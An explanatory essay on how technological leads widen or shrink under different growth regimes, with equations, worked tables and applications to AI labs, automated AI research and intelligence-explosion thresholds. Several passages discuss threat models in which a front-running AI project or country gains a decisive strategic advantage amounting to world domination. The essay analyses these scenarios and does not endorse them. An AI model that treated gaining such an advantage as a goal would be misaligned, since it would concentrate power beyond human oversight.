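# Exponential and superexponential growth: when technological leads widen or shrink

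## What it means for a lead to widen or shrink

A technological lead is the distance between the actor furthest along in developing a technology (the leader) and another actor (the follower). Either may be a company, a country or a bloc of countries. If one AI developer is six months ahead of another, the follower's systems will be able to do in six months what the leader's can do today. Will the follower be closer or further behind in three years?

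Whether a lead widens or shrinks depends on how fast each developer improves, whether progress makes further progress easier, and how much the follower can copy. It also depends on what "behind" means, and people who disagree about a lead are sometimes only measuring it differently.

### Three measures of a lead

Suppose a single number describes how good each developer's technology is, such as the amount of useful work a system does per dollar. The ratio lead is the leader's number divided by the follower's. The absolute difference is the leader's number minus the follower's. The time lag is the time between the leader reaching a given level and the follower reaching it.

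Whether a lead has widened can depend on how it is measured. Suppose two developers both double their level every year, and the follower is six months behind. When the follower is at 100, the leader is at about 141. Three years later, they are at 800 and about 1,131. The difference has grown eightfold, from 41 to 331, but the time lag is still six months and the ratio is still 1.41.

Economists have the same trouble with incomes. A column on the economics site VoxEU describes two people in Vietnam who earned $1 and $10 a day in 1986 and, after thirty years of growth, would earn $8 and $80. The ratio is unchanged, but the gap in dollars is eight times as large. The relative Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from zero, when everyone has the same income, to one, when a single person has all of it. For the world as a whole, it fell from 0.739 in 1975 to 0.631 in 2010, while the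 version that counts absolute gaps rose steeply.

The ratio and the time lag can also change differently when the pace of progress changes. The ratio is the factor by which the leader grew during the lag, so a short lag in a fast period can mean a larger ratio than a long lag in a slow one. The table shows three invented cases.

| Case | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Difference | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
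| Steady pace: start (doubling yearly) | 141 | 100 | 1.41 | 41 | 6 months |
| Steady pace: three years on | 1,131 | 800 | 1.41 | 331 | 6 months |
| Pace quickens: start (50% a year) | 150 | 100 | 1.5 | 50 | 12 months |
| Pace quickens: later (quadrupling yearly) | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 6 months |
| Pace slows: start (doubling yearly) | 200 | 100 | 2 | 100 | 12 months |
| Pace slows: later (10% a year) | 1,210 | 1,000 | 1.21 | 210 | 24 months |

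A lead can be measured as a delay, meaning the time between the leader reaching a level and the follower reaching it, or as the ratio of the leader's current level to the follower's. These measures can move in opposite directions when the growth rate changes. If growth speeds up enough, the follower can halve its delay and still fall further behind in relative terms, and if growth slows enough, the delay can double while the ratio shrinks.

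*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a lead during accelerating progress. An AI project starts a year ahead, and spying, sales and leaks cut its lead to six months, but by then technology is advancing 10 to 100 times faster than it did in the Industrial Revolution. Six months would then be worth 5 to 50 years of progress at the Industrial Revolution's pace. (The post says 15 to 150 years, which would require even faster progress.) Kokotajlo later added a note saying that the original argument "made a big mistake", so the post is weak support for the idea that a project could hold such a lead. The arithmetic for converting months into years of progress doesn't depend on that argument.

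The time lag is a practical measure because it is always in years, whatever is being compared, and it requires a long historical record only for the leader. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) used it to compare 185 countries with the United States in their use of ten technologies, from electricity to the internet. By this method, China's income per person in 2000 matched that of the United States in 1894, a lag of 106 years. Ireland's lag fell from 56 years in 1950 to 13 in 2000.

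A lag of 56 years means that the leader was at the follower's present level 56 years ago. The follower may take more or less time than that to reach the leader's present level, because it may grow at a different rate. Ireland, for example, took 50 years to achieve income growth that had taken the United States 93. If the follower is below the lowest level in the leader's records, the method gives only a minimum lag. The American income series starts in 1820, so for China in 1970 the economists could say only that the lag exceeded 150 years.

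Leads in AI are hard to quantify because capability has no natural unit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many tests into one index. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 index points. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150, and its GPT-5.5, which scored 158. These scores don't mean that the newer model is 5 percent better, because the zero point of such an index is a convention.

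Even the four-month figure is less certain than it looks. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, which suggests that the lag is growing slightly. But Epoch counts an open model as having caught up once its score is not significantly worse than the closed model's. If the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher, the 2026 figure would be six months. That two-month difference is twice the apparent growth in the lag. Closed developers also hold back some of their strongest models, so the true gap is probably larger under either definition.

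Press reports on the United States and China mix the measures. In October 2026 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months. China Daily is state-owned, but both figures could be right, because a small percentage gap can go with a long delay, particularly on tests that have a maximum score. A model that answers 98 percent of questions correctly beats one at 95 percent by about 3 percent, yet the weaker model makes two and a half times as many errors, and eliminating the extra ones could take a long time. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

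Which measure to use depends on the purpose. The time lag is the right one for working out how much warning time there is. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, treats the delay between closed and open models in hacking ability as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed systems before open models offer similar abilities without the safeguards. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the institute estimates this delay at four to seven months. Predicting who would win a contest requires the ratio, or something close to it. The absolute difference is the least useful of the three for judging whether a leader is pulling away, because it tends to grow when both sides are growing.

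### Growth rates and the shapes of growth

A proportional growth rate is the change in a quantity relative to its size. Going from 100 to 110 in a year is 10 percent growth, and so is going from 1,000 to 1,100. Longer calculations are easier with the rate, written *g*, in logarithmic units, because rates in these units add up over time. A *g* of 0.69 per year (the natural logarithm of 2) means doubling every year, and three years of it add up to 2.07, which is three doublings, or a factor of eight. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by *g*, so an economy growing at 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years.

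Charts of growth often use a logarithmic scale, on which equal vertical distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Growth at a constant proportional rate appears as a straight line. When two developers' progress is plotted this way, the vertical gap between their lines shows the ratio lead and the horizontal gap shows the time lag. If the lines are straight and parallel, both gaps stay constant. If both lines steepen together, the same time lag corresponds to a larger ratio lead.

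Exponential growth is growth at a constant proportional rate. The series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 is exponential because each number is twice the one before. An economy that grows by 1 percent a year forever is also growing exponentially, though people often use "exponential" to mean "very fast". The closest real example over a long period is income per person in the richest economies, which has risen by roughly 2 percent a year for about 150 years, according to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021).

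In subexponential growth, the proportional rate falls over time. The series 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 is subexponential because each step adds a larger amount (3, 5, 7, 9) but a smaller percentage (300, 125, 78 and 56 percent). So a curve that bends upward on an ordinary chart is not necessarily exponential.

In superexponential growth, the proportional growth rate rises. The series 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 grows by a factor of two, then three, four and five. Davidson finds this pattern in estimates of total world output over the last 10,000 years. In these estimates, annual growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 percent to 0.3 percent, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 percent to 3 percent. The oldest figures are reconstructions, and the case for acceleration depends fairly heavily on them.

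Hyperbolic growth is an extreme form of superexponential growth whose equation reaches infinity at a finite date. If a technology's first doubling took a year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on, infinitely many doublings would fit inside two years. Trammell and Korinek point out in *Economic growth under transformative AI* that basic physics rules this out, but that growth could resemble such a curve for a period, until a limit such as land or energy constrains it.

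A quantity can grow superexponentially for a time and then slow down. World population took nearly seven centuries to double from a quarter of a billion to half a billion, but only 37 years, from 1950 to 1987, to double from 2.5 to 5 billion. Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023) dates the peak growth rate, 2.2 percent a year, to 1962 and 1963. The rate has since halved, and on United Nations projections a doubling will again take about a century by the 2080s. A forecaster who extended the accelerating trend in 1960 would have been wrong within a decade, despite having several centuries of supporting data.

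### Why people ask

Much of the interest comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that the front-runner in AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes this definition, then asks whether a country could gain such an advantage through economic growth alone.

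Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarised Bostrom's chapter on this subject for an online reading group. In Bostrom's historical examples, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of their closest rivals. Gaps of that size have not usually had much effect on the outcome. Bostrom worried that AI progress might accelerate so sharply that a project starting just behind the leader would be far inferior by the time the leader reached superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. This is an extreme form of the quickening case in the table.

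The same post includes a reply by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that new technologies usually spread because their owners earn more by selling them widely than by hoarding them. He added that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which Christiano thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same calculation, a team with a hundred times the budget would need a jump only a hundredth as large, so the argument is weaker for larger leaders.

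RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) put both expectations into one simulation model and ran it over a wide range of assumptions. The results fell into two groups. In some runs, the spread of technology and the frictions of building up capital eroded early leads. In others, feedback passed a critical threshold, and even a modest lead compounded into extreme dominance. Self-improving AI was one route to dominance, but a leader could also pull away without it, by learning from the data its products generated or by investing its profits in infrastructure that rivals could not match. Such simulations are good for finding the threshold, but they cannot establish which side of it the world is on, which is mostly a matter of measurement.

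### The steps of an answer

To work out whether a particular lead will widen or shrink, an analyst has to do roughly the following, in this order.

1. Choose the measure, because a question about warning time and a question about relative strength can have opposite answers.
2. Write the growth equation, which states how the speed of progress depends on the level already reached and on the resources that go into research.
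3. Estimate the equation's parameters from data. The most important is how much further progress a given increase in research buys.
4. Add limits and copying: scarce computing power, slow experiments, any ceiling on the technology, and the speed at which the follower can pick up what the leader has found.
5. Vary the assumptions across their plausible range and see whether the lead still moves in the same direction.
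6. Judge what the result is worth. A leader whose ratio has doubled still has to turn it into wealth or power before the follower catches up or other parties intervene.

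## Working out what each kind of growth does to a lead

In the simplest case, two developers' technologies follow the same growth equation and neither developer learns from the other. The follower differs from the leader only in starting from a lower level. Real rivals have different budgets and often copy each other, but leaving out both factors shows how much the lead would widen or shrink from the shape of growth alone.

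Let *x* be the level of a developer's technology and *t* the time in years. The growth equation is

dx/dt = k x^(1+s)

The left side is the speed of progress, or how much *x* rises per year. The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The feedback exponent, *s*, measures how strongly the current level helps or hinders further progress. Dividing both sides by *x* gives the proportional growth rate, *g* = k x^s. If *s* is 1, a developer that doubles its level also doubles its growth rate. If *s* is zero, the growth rate is *k* at every level, so growth is exponential. If *s* is −0.5, a developer that quadruples its level halves its growth rate.

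Several fields use this equation. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies it to technology that improves itself once machines do all the research. *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* (Karev and Koonin, 2013) applies it to self-copying molecules of the kind that may have preceded life. Biologists want to know which molecule comes to dominate the mixture, which is the same problem as whether a lead widens.

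### The equation for the ratio

Write x₁ for the leader's level and x₂ for the follower's, so that the ratio lead is R = x₁/x₂. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference: ln R = ln x₁ − ln x₂. The logarithm of a quantity changes at that quantity's proportional growth rate, so ln R changes at the leader's growth rate minus the follower's:

d(ln R)/dt = k(x₁^s − x₂^s)

The leader's level, x₁, is larger than the follower's, x₂. If *s* is positive, x₁^s is larger than x₂^s, so the leader grows proportionally faster and the ratio rises. If *s* is zero, both powers equal 1 and the ratio stays constant. If *s* is negative, x₁^s is smaller than x₂^s, so the follower grows proportionally faster and the ratio falls towards 1. It can't fall below 1, because two developers at the same level would grow at the same rate and stay level.

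This result holds for any growth rate that depends only on a developer's own level, whether or not it is a power of *x*. The ratio widens if the growth rate rises with the level and narrows if it falls.

Forethought illustrates the difference with national economies. US output is about eight times UK output, and if both grow at the same exponential rate, it will still be eight times as large in a century. If both instead grew according to the equation with *s* = 1, with no trade or copying, UK output would have grown by only 7 percent by the time US output doubled, and the ratio would have risen to 15.

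On a logarithmic chart, the exponential case appears as two parallel straight lines. The absolute gap doubles every time the outputs do, but readers can easily misread the parallel lines as showing a fixed gap.

### Hyperbolic growth, worked through

Solving the equation gives the level at every date. The method is to put everything involving *x* on one side and everything involving time on the other, which a teaching page from the MAA, the Mathematical Association of America, does for a population:

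x^−(1+s) dx = k dt

Integrating both sides from a starting level x₀ at time zero gives

x(t) = (x₀^(−s) − s k t)^(−1/s)

If *s* is positive, the quantity in brackets falls steadily and reaches zero at t* = 1/(s k x₀^s). Since *x* is that quantity raised to a negative power, *x* grows without bound as *t* approaches t*. Aghion, Jones and Jones derive the same date for the case where *k* is 1. A higher starting level makes t* earlier, so the leader's t* comes before the follower's.

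With *s* = 1 and *k* = 1, a leader that starts at 1 is 10 percent ahead of a follower that starts at 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The solution simplifies to 1/(1 − *t*) for the leader and 1/(1.1 − *t*) for the follower, so the ratio of leader to follower is (1.1 − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
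| 0.99 | 100 | 9.1 | 11 | 91 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 101 | 990 |

The follower grows almost elevenfold in the period covered by the table, and its growth accelerates throughout. It falls behind only because the leader grows a thousandfold.

Most of the widening comes very late. Halfway to the leader's date, at *t* = 0.5, the leader has doubled its level and the ratio is still only 1.2. An observer with slightly noisy measurements could reasonably conclude at that point that the lead was stable. If *τ* is the time left until the leader's date and *D* is the time lag, the solution can be rearranged as

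R = (1 + D/τ)^(1/s)

The ratio stays close to 1 while the remaining time is many times the lag, then rises rapidly once the remaining time is about as short as the lag. In the example, the lag is 0.1, so the ratio reaches 2 when 0.1 remains.

### What the infinite date means

The equation has to stop being accurate at some point before t*, but nothing in it shows when.

The best-known case is a forecast of world population. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted almost 2,000 years of population estimates to a hyperbolic curve and found that the curve became infinite in late 2026. They named Friday 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday, as doomsday, though the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that the world has since gone from roughly 3 billion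 people to just over 8 billion. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

According to the historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, the curve gave fairly accurate projections through the 1980s and began to falter only around 1993. But the equation requires the growth rate to rise with the population, and the rate stopped rising within three years of publication, some thirty years before the population visibly left the curve. Anyone testing a hyperbolic model should therefore look at the growth rate first, because the level can stay near the curve long after the mechanism behind it has stopped working.

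The date also depends on the fitting method. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* reports faster-than-exponential growth in population and economic output, with a critical date of 2052, give or take ten years. That range doesn't overlap with von Foerster's, although both analyses drew on the same broad history. The paper treats its date as a transition to some qualitatively new behaviour, which is more sensible than reading it as a literal infinity.

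The same caution applies to ratios. The lead reaches 101 to 1 in the example only because the equation still holds when the leader has grown a thousandfold. If the leader stalled at a level of 10, the ratio would peak at 2, and the follower would catch up a tenth of a year later.

### Why the time lag stays constant

In the table, the follower reaches a level of 5 at time 0.9, and the leader reached it at time 0.8. The follower reaches 10 at time 1, and the leader reached it at time 0.9. The lag stays at 0.1 while the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's rises from 1.1 to 101.

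This is true of every value of *s*. The speed of progress in the equation depends only on the developer's current level. When the follower arrives at a level that the leader passed some time ago, it therefore has exactly the speed that the leader had at that moment, so a moment later it is again where the leader was a moment later. It retraces the leader's whole path with a fixed delay *D*:

x₂(t) = x₁(t − D)

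So if both developers follow the same equation and neither copies the other, feedback cannot lengthen or shorten a lead measured in time, however strong the feedback is.

Since the ratio is the factor by which the leader grew during the lag, a steady growth rate gives

R = e^(gD)

Forethought puts the recent doubling time of national output at roughly 30 years. An eightfold lead in output is three doublings, or a lag of about 90 years at that pace.

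Suppose instead that one AI developer is six months behind another. If the technology improves tenfold a year, the leader's level is 3.2 times the follower's, because 3.2 is roughly the square root of ten. If progress speeds up to a thousandfold a year and the lag is still six months, the ratio becomes 32. To keep the ratio at 3.2, the follower would have to cut its lag to two months.

When growth is changing quickly, it matters that the *g* in the formula is the average growth rate over the lag, not the current rate. At time 0.99 in the hyperbolic example, the leader's current growth rate is 100 and the lag is 0.1. Putting those numbers into the formula gives a ratio of about 22,000, but the true ratio is 11, because the leader's growth rate was only about 9 a tenth of a year earlier and stayed well below 100 for most of the lag.

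The two measures are easy to confuse. Kokotajlo described a set of projects that each build on public innovations and on private ones they have hoarded. The project with the largest hoard innovates slightly faster, so its margin over the next project grows. This is correct if the margin is counted in innovations, but the lag in years could still stay constant or even shrink, because every project is innovating faster than before. Kokotajlo later acknowledged the mistake of treating the two measures as interchangeable.

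The time lag has another advantage for a technology like AI, which has no natural unit. Changing the scale changes the ratio, but not when each developer reached a given level. If an analyst measures *x* squared instead of *x*, the ratio is squared and *s* is halved, but *s* keeps its sign, so a widening ratio still widens. Switching to a logarithmic scale is more serious, because exponential growth in *x* becomes a steady addition of points, and the ratio of one developer's points to the other's shrinks towards 1.

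In chess ratings, the difference in points plays the role of the ratio, and dividing one rating by another is meaningless. Kokotajlo, who borrowed the system to compare the military strength of nations, notes that a 400-point advantage gives about a 90 percent chance of winning. A player rated 1,900 has the same chance against one rated 1,500 as a player rated 2,800 has against one rated 2,400.

### Acceleration without an infinite date

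A lead can widen without limit even if the equation never reaches infinity. Consider

dx/dt = k x ln x

for levels above 1. The growth rate is now k ln x. It rises with the level, but slowly: going from 10 to 100 adds as much to the growth rate as going from 100 to 1,000. This equation lies between exponential and hyperbolic growth, and Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses it to show that growth can be superexponential without ever becoming infinite.

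To see what happens to a lead, work with the logarithm of *x*. Since ln x grows at the constant rate *k*, it is an ordinary exponential:

ln x(t) = (ln x₀) e^(kt)

The same is true of the difference between the two developers' logarithms, which is ln R. If the ratio starts at R₀, then

R(t) = R₀^(e^(kt))

With *k* = 1, a starting ratio of 1.1 grows to 1.3 after one year, 2 after two, 6.8 after three, 182 after four and 1.4 million after five. The ratio is finite at every date. The time lag is constant here too, because the speed of progress still depends only on the level.

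Aghion, Jones and Jones call this kind of growth, in which growth rates rise without bound but are finite at any given time, a Type I growth explosion. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. The distinction matters less for leads than one might expect, because if physical limits stop both processes at some large finite level, either can produce a very large ratio along the way.

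Whether a lead widens depends on what causes the acceleration. In one of the economists' Type I examples, machines do every task in producing goods, and technology improves at a steady rate for reasons outside the economy. The growth rate of output then rises every year, so growth is superexponential. But if two countries share that technology and save the same fraction of their output, they grow at the same rate as each other at every moment, whatever their sizes, and the ratio between their outputs never changes. The time lag shrinks, because the follower always needs the same proportional growth to reach the leader's current output, and it grows faster each year.

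So the ratio equation applies when each developer's rate of progress depends on its own level. If both speed up because, for example, they can buy the same improving chips, their growth depends on the calendar date, and the argument for a constant lag fails.

Most real cases probably combine the two causes. In the opening table's invented example of a quickening pace, growth went from 50 percent a year to quadrupling every year. The ratio rose from 1.5 to 2, and the lag fell from 12 months to six. If the acceleration had come entirely from each developer's own level, the lag would have stayed at 12 months and the ratio would have reached 4. If the cause had been entirely shared, the ratio would have stayed at 1.5 and the lag would have dropped to about three and a half months. The table's figures fall between these results, which would require either a mixture of causes or some copying by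 the follower.

### When growth slows down

With a negative feedback exponent, each proportional gain is harder than the last. When *s* = −0.5 and *k* = 2, the speed of progress is twice the square root of the level *x*, so the square root of *x* rises by 1 each year. If the leader starts at 4 and the follower at 1, their levels after *t* years are (2 + *t*)² and (1 + *t*)².

After eight years the leader is at 100 and the follower is at 81. The ratio has fallen from 4 to 1.23, while the absolute gap has grown from 3 to 19. After 98 years they are at 10,000 and 9,801, so the ratio is 1.02 and the gap is 199, though the follower has been exactly one year behind throughout.

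The gap grows because it changes at the leader's speed minus the follower's, which is

k(x₁^(1+s) − x₂^(1+s))

This is positive as long as 1 + s is positive. For every *s* between −1 and 0, the leader therefore progresses faster in absolute terms but more slowly in proportional terms. At −1, both developers add the same amount each year, so the absolute gap stays constant. Below −1, progress slows so much that even the absolute gap shrinks.

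| Feedback exponent | Kind of growth | Ratio lead | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | Hyperbolic | Grows | Grows |
| 0 | Exponential | Constant | Grows |
| Between −1 and 0 | Subexponential | Shrinks towards 1 | Grows |
| −1 | Linear | Shrinks towards 1 | Constant |
| Below −1 | Slower than linear | Shrinks towards 1 | Shrinks |

### When one developer has a faster underlying pace

So far both developers have had the same *k*. A developer with more researchers or better management might have a higher *k*, and whether that advantage outweighs a head start depends on *s*.

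Karev and Koonin repeat biologists' slogans for the three outcomes: "survival of the fittest" under exponential growth, "survival of the common" under superexponential growth, and "survival of everybody" under subexponential growth. Here the fittest molecule is the one with the highest *k*, and the common one is the one that starts out most abundant.

With subexponential growth, the starting positions stop mattering. Karev and Koonin show that each molecule's share of the total settles at a fixed value that depends only on the growth constants. For two developers, the ratio between them tends to (k₁/k₂)^(−1/s), so a lasting advantage in *k* gives a lasting but limited lead. With *s* at −0.5, the exponent is 2, and a developer whose *k* is 10 percent higher ends up 21 percent ahead, whether it started in front or far behind.

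This result is less reliable for a follower that is very far behind. Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026), in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, point out that in the simple equation the growth rate rises without limit as the level approaches zero, so no molecule can ever die out. They regard this as an artefact. When they modelled the chemistry in detail, rare molecules grew at an ordinary finite rate and some went extinct. The same problem arises with technology. With *s* at −0.5, a newcomer at one ten-thousandth of the leader's level would have a growth rate a hundred times the leader's, which is hard to believe of a firm that has just hired its first engineers.

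With hyperbolic growth, a head start can matter more than the underlying pace. The infinite date is t* = 1/(s g), where *g* is the developer's growth rate at the start, so the developer growing faster at the start reaches it first. In the worked example, the follower started at 1/1.1 of the leader's level. If its *k* were 5 percent higher than the leader's, its infinite date would be 1.05, compared with 1 for the leader. It would need a *k* more than 10 percent higher to win. A slightly better research organisation that starts slightly too late therefore never catches up, and the ratio between the two keeps widening.

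With exponential growth, any difference in growth rates eventually decides the outcome, but it may take a long time. Suppose the leader grows by a constant 40 percent a year and the follower by a constant 30 percent, with no feedback. The ratio of the leader's level to the follower's is multiplied each year by 1.4/1.3, or about 1.077. It doubles in 9.4 years and rises by a factor of 4.4 over 20 years.

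The time lag also lengthens, which never happened when both developers followed the same equation. If the leader starts 30 percent ahead, the follower needs one year to reach the leader's current level. Ten years later, the follower needs nearly four years to reach the level the leader has by then.

Neither developer in this example hinders the other, so the follower keeps growing even as its share of the total shrinks. But when exponential growers compete for a common resource, the type with the highest capacity for growth eventually drives out all the others, a standard result in ecology described by Kovács and colleagues.

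Because the ratio depends on the difference between two growth rates, small errors in measuring them have large effects. If the true rates were 36 and 34 percent instead of 40 and 30, the ratio would take about 47 years to double, five times as long. If the follower is growing at 40 percent and the leader at 30, the follower erases a twofold lead in 9.4 years and then moves ahead.

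## Writing the growth equation for AI-automated research

The equation dx/dt = k x^(1+s) leaves out the researchers. Economists put them back with an idea production function, which for AI software can take the form

dS/dt = k L^a S^(1−b)

*S* is the level of a developer's software, meaning its algorithms and training methods, *L* is the developer's research labour, and *k* again sets the overall pace. Papers use various Greek letters for the exponents, and the meaning of beta varies between them, so *a* and *b* are safer.

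The exponent *a* captures crowding. People who work on a problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so *a* is usually below 1. If it is 0.6, doubling the staff speeds up progress by 52 percent. The exponent *b* captures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by *S* gives the growth rate, g = k L^a S^(−b). If *b* is 0.5 and the staff stays the same size, each doubling of the software level cuts the growth rate by 29 percent.

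### What extra researchers are worth

With a constant staff, this is the subexponential case from before, with *s* equal to −b. Real labs keep hiring, and if labour grows at a steady rate *n*, hiring raises the growth rate of software while the increasing difficulty of finding ideas lowers it. The two effects balance when g = (a/b)n. The fraction a/b is the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

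Now take two developers whose labour grows at the same rate. Both end up with the same growth rate, so k L₁^a S₁^(−b) must equal k L₂^a S₂^(−b), and solving for the ratio lead gives

R = (L₁/L₂)^r

Twice the labour yields a 1.4-fold lead in software at r = 0.5, a 2.3-fold lead at r = 1.2, and a fourfold lead at r = 2. In each case, the lead stops widening once it reaches that value.

The lead takes a few years to approach its long-run value. Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.5, so that *r* is 1.2, and both labs double their staff every year. If two labs are level and one doubles its staff overnight, its software level will be 1.4 times its rival's after one year, 1.7 times after two and 2.1 times after five. If a lab instead starts with twice its rival's software level but the same staff, that ratio falls to 1.1 in five years.

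If staffs double every year, a lab with half the leader's staff will have the leader's current staff in a year, so its time lag settles at one year whatever *r* is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at leading AI labs grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. At those rates, having twice the staff gives a lead of about eight months to a year.

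### Letting AI do the research

Suppose AI systems take over all the research, and the stock of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *L* is proportional to *S*. Substituting this into the production function gives

dS/dt = k′ S^(1+a−b)

where k′ absorbs the constant of proportionality. This is the growth equation of the previous section with a feedback exponent of

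s = a − b = b(r − 1)

If *r* is above 1, *s* is positive and growth is hyperbolic. If *r* is below 1, growth is subexponential even though no human is involved. Under this equation, full automation isn't enough to cause an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring one.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, explain the threshold with a reinvestment example. A system has 200 units of input and produces 20 units of output, of which it reinvests 2, so its inputs grow by 1 percent. Once inputs have doubled to 400, growing them by another 1 percent takes 4 units, which requires an output of 40. Growth speeds up if output has more than doubled by then and slows down if it has less than doubled.

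They also need a single unit for software progress, since better software makes models more capable as well as cheaper to run. They count software as having doubled when an improvement helps research as much as a doubling of efficiency would. This makes *L* proportional to *S* by definition, but *S* is then harder to measure.

The table compares a leader and a follower with equal chips and fully automated research. The follower is six months behind, the leader's software initially improves threefold a year, and *b* is 0.5.

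| Returns to research (r) | Feedback exponent (s) | Ratio at start | After 3 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 4.5 |

The lag is six months throughout. In the last row, the leader's software has improved about 47,000-fold by the sixth year, so the 4.5 depends on the assumption that algorithms can improve that much.

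The returns to research determine whether the ratio widens, but not how fast. If *r* were still 1.2 but *b* were 2 instead of 0.5, *s* would be 0.4 and the acceleration would be four times as strong. Steady growth in the past is not enough to estimate this acceleration, because how fast software grew relative to research effort gives only *r*, which is *a*/*b*, and not *a* and *b* separately.

### When AI does only part of the work

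Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company as delegating a growing share of AI development to its models, but adds that a system able to design and build its own successor does not yet exist. To cover such intermediate cases, let *m* be the percentage by which a lab's total research effort rises when its software improves by 1 percent. It is zero when humans do everything and 1 in the fully automated case above. The feedback exponent becomes

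s = am − b = b(rm − 1)

so the ratio widens only if *r* times *m* exceeds 1.

The value of *m* depends on how human and machine work combine. Under the Cobb–Douglas form, a common assumption in growth economics, *m* is the share of research tasks that AI performs. With *r* at 1.2, AI would have to do 83 percent of the research before growth accelerated without further hiring. With *r* at 2, it would have to do half, and with *r* at 1, all of it. With *r* below 1, even full automation would not be enough.

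Partial automation affects leads well before this threshold. In the earlier example of two labs with equal chips, one with twice the human staff, the larger lab's lead settles at 2.3 without AI, at 2.8 if AI does half the research, and at 8 if AI does three quarters. Automation raises the final lead because each improvement the extra staff make also speeds up the AI's share of the work. But the lead takes much longer to build. If both staffs double yearly, then as the lead nears its final level, the remaining shortfall halves every 1.7 years without AI and only every 6.7 years with three quarters of the work automated.

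The Cobb–Douglas form makes a favorable assumption about AI, which is that enough machine work can make up for any shortage of human work. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) makes the effect of AI depend on the strength of bottlenecks, the share of tasks AI performs, and how productive it is at them. Suppose a project is a sequence of steps and AI does nine tenths of the work instantly. The project takes a tenth as long, but improving the AI further at those steps doesn't shorten it. At that point *m* is zero and *s* is back to −b. A lead could therefore widen as AI takes over the easier tasks, then shrink while people still do the hard ones.

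A different objection applies even with no humans left in the process. The production function treats *a* as a constant, which implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible because no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to design, install and test improvements in sequence. In Trammell's model, either the number of researchers or the technology for dividing up and recombining their work limits research, whichever is scarcer. If the number of researchers who can usefully work at once grows more slowly than the number available, the slower growth limits research. Suppose the usable number rises by *p* percent for each 1 percent improvement in software, and *p* is below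 1. Then *p* replaces *m*, and *r* above 1 no longer guarantees acceleration.

Nobody has measured *p*. Trammell thinks that the ability to coordinate research has historically kept up with the number of researchers. He expects a large one-time jump in that ability when machines take over research, since copies of a model can share code and experiment logs without years of training. In a less encouraging early result, Cunningham and a METR team had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding them at roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement. This result comes from a single task and a single run, and it doesn't separate the effect of crowding from the exhaustion of easy ideas.

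### The core loop and its calibration

Cunningham and colleagues avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for full automation or superexponential growth. They instead define self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress even if outside inputs such as human labour or training compute don't grow. This means that *s* is positive in the equation. Growth at k x ln x, from the previous section, would qualify even though it doesn't reach infinity in finite time.

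In the core feedback loop, better algorithms make models more capable for the same training compute, and more capable models find better algorithms faster. The effects of these two steps multiply, so *m* is the product of how much capability rises with better algorithms and how much research effort rises with capability. The condition is still that *r* times *m* exceeds 1.

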